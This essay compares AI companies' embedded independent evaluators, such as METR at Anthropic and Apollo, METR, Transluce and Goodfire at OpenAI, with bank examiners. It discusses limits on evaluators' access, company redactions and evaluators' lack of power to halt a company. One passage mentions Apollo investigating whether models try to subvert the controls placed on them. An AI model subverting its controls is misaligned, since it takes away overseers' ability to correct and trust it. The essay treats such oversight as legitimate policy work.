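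Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the first team would come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, and kept the right to require some redactions.

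OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Their work is narrower than a resident examiner's. Apollo Research describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, according to the OpenAI text that Mowshowitz quotes. The same text says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire look more like a consultant than an examiner.

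NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

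These restrictions matter because staff often know about problems that the documents leave out. A bank inspector who could interview only approved employees would have trouble discovering that developers had tried 200 versions of a model and kept the one with the lowest capital requirement.

### Who decides what the public learns

Bank supervisors can demand a bank's secrets because the law obliges them to keep most of what they see confidential. As a result, the public rarely learns why a supervisor approved a model. Evaluators embedded in AI companies publish reports, which is an advantage over bank supervision, but the companies have an interest in what those reports contain.

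Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. But information about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk.

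In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

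Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A better arrangement would give a public authority all the evidence in confidence and let outside evaluators publish their conclusions. The authority could then check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid embarrassing information.

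### The missing power to stop a company

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, criticised the comparison with banks in a CNBC report summarised by 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Examiners at large American banks can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force changes in management, whereas embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thought that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

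Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also questions METR's independence and size. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models for research. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A small team can still find a serious problem, as bank inspectors do, but it can't watch everything. It also needs some protection against losing access when it reports bad news.

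Unlike the voluntary schemes, a law could give evaluators a right of access that the company can't withdraw and give a public authority the power to act on what they find. Experts cited by Reuters warned that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies building the most powerful models could dictate how outsiders examine them.

Legal power would not solve every problem. Hill pointed out that examiners have failed to prevent major bank collapses and have often been accused of being too close to the banks they supervise. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large companies over smaller competitors. An AI authority could rotate its staff to reduce the risk that they become too close to the companies, and could reduce the cost burden by placing resident evaluators only at the few companies with the most capable systems.

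### A template or false assurance

People who see bank supervision as a template make a good case that supervisors need access inside AI developers. Testing a finished model from outside misses what happens during training and inside the company, and no developer will publish all of that. Patrick Harker's argument that bank examiners already have tools for overseeing AI is also persuasive for banks, where the examiner can limit the business that uses the system.

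The critics fear that the comparison will make voluntary reviews look like supervision. Hill remarked that AI companies seem to want someone to look inside the company and tell the public that all is well. According to NPR, however, METR's report on Anthropic raised concern in the field about how close companies are to building more powerful models with little human help. An embedded evaluator can evidently publish unwelcome conclusions, at least while the company tolerates them.

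The critics are nevertheless right that embedded evaluators should not be compared to bank examiners. The public can infer much less from an evaluator's silence than from an examiner's, because the examiner could have acted, while the evaluator may have lacked access, time or permission to publish. Companies should drop the comparison until a public authority can act on the evaluators' findings. In the meantime, they could publish each recommendation they receive, what they did about it, and whether it delayed a release.
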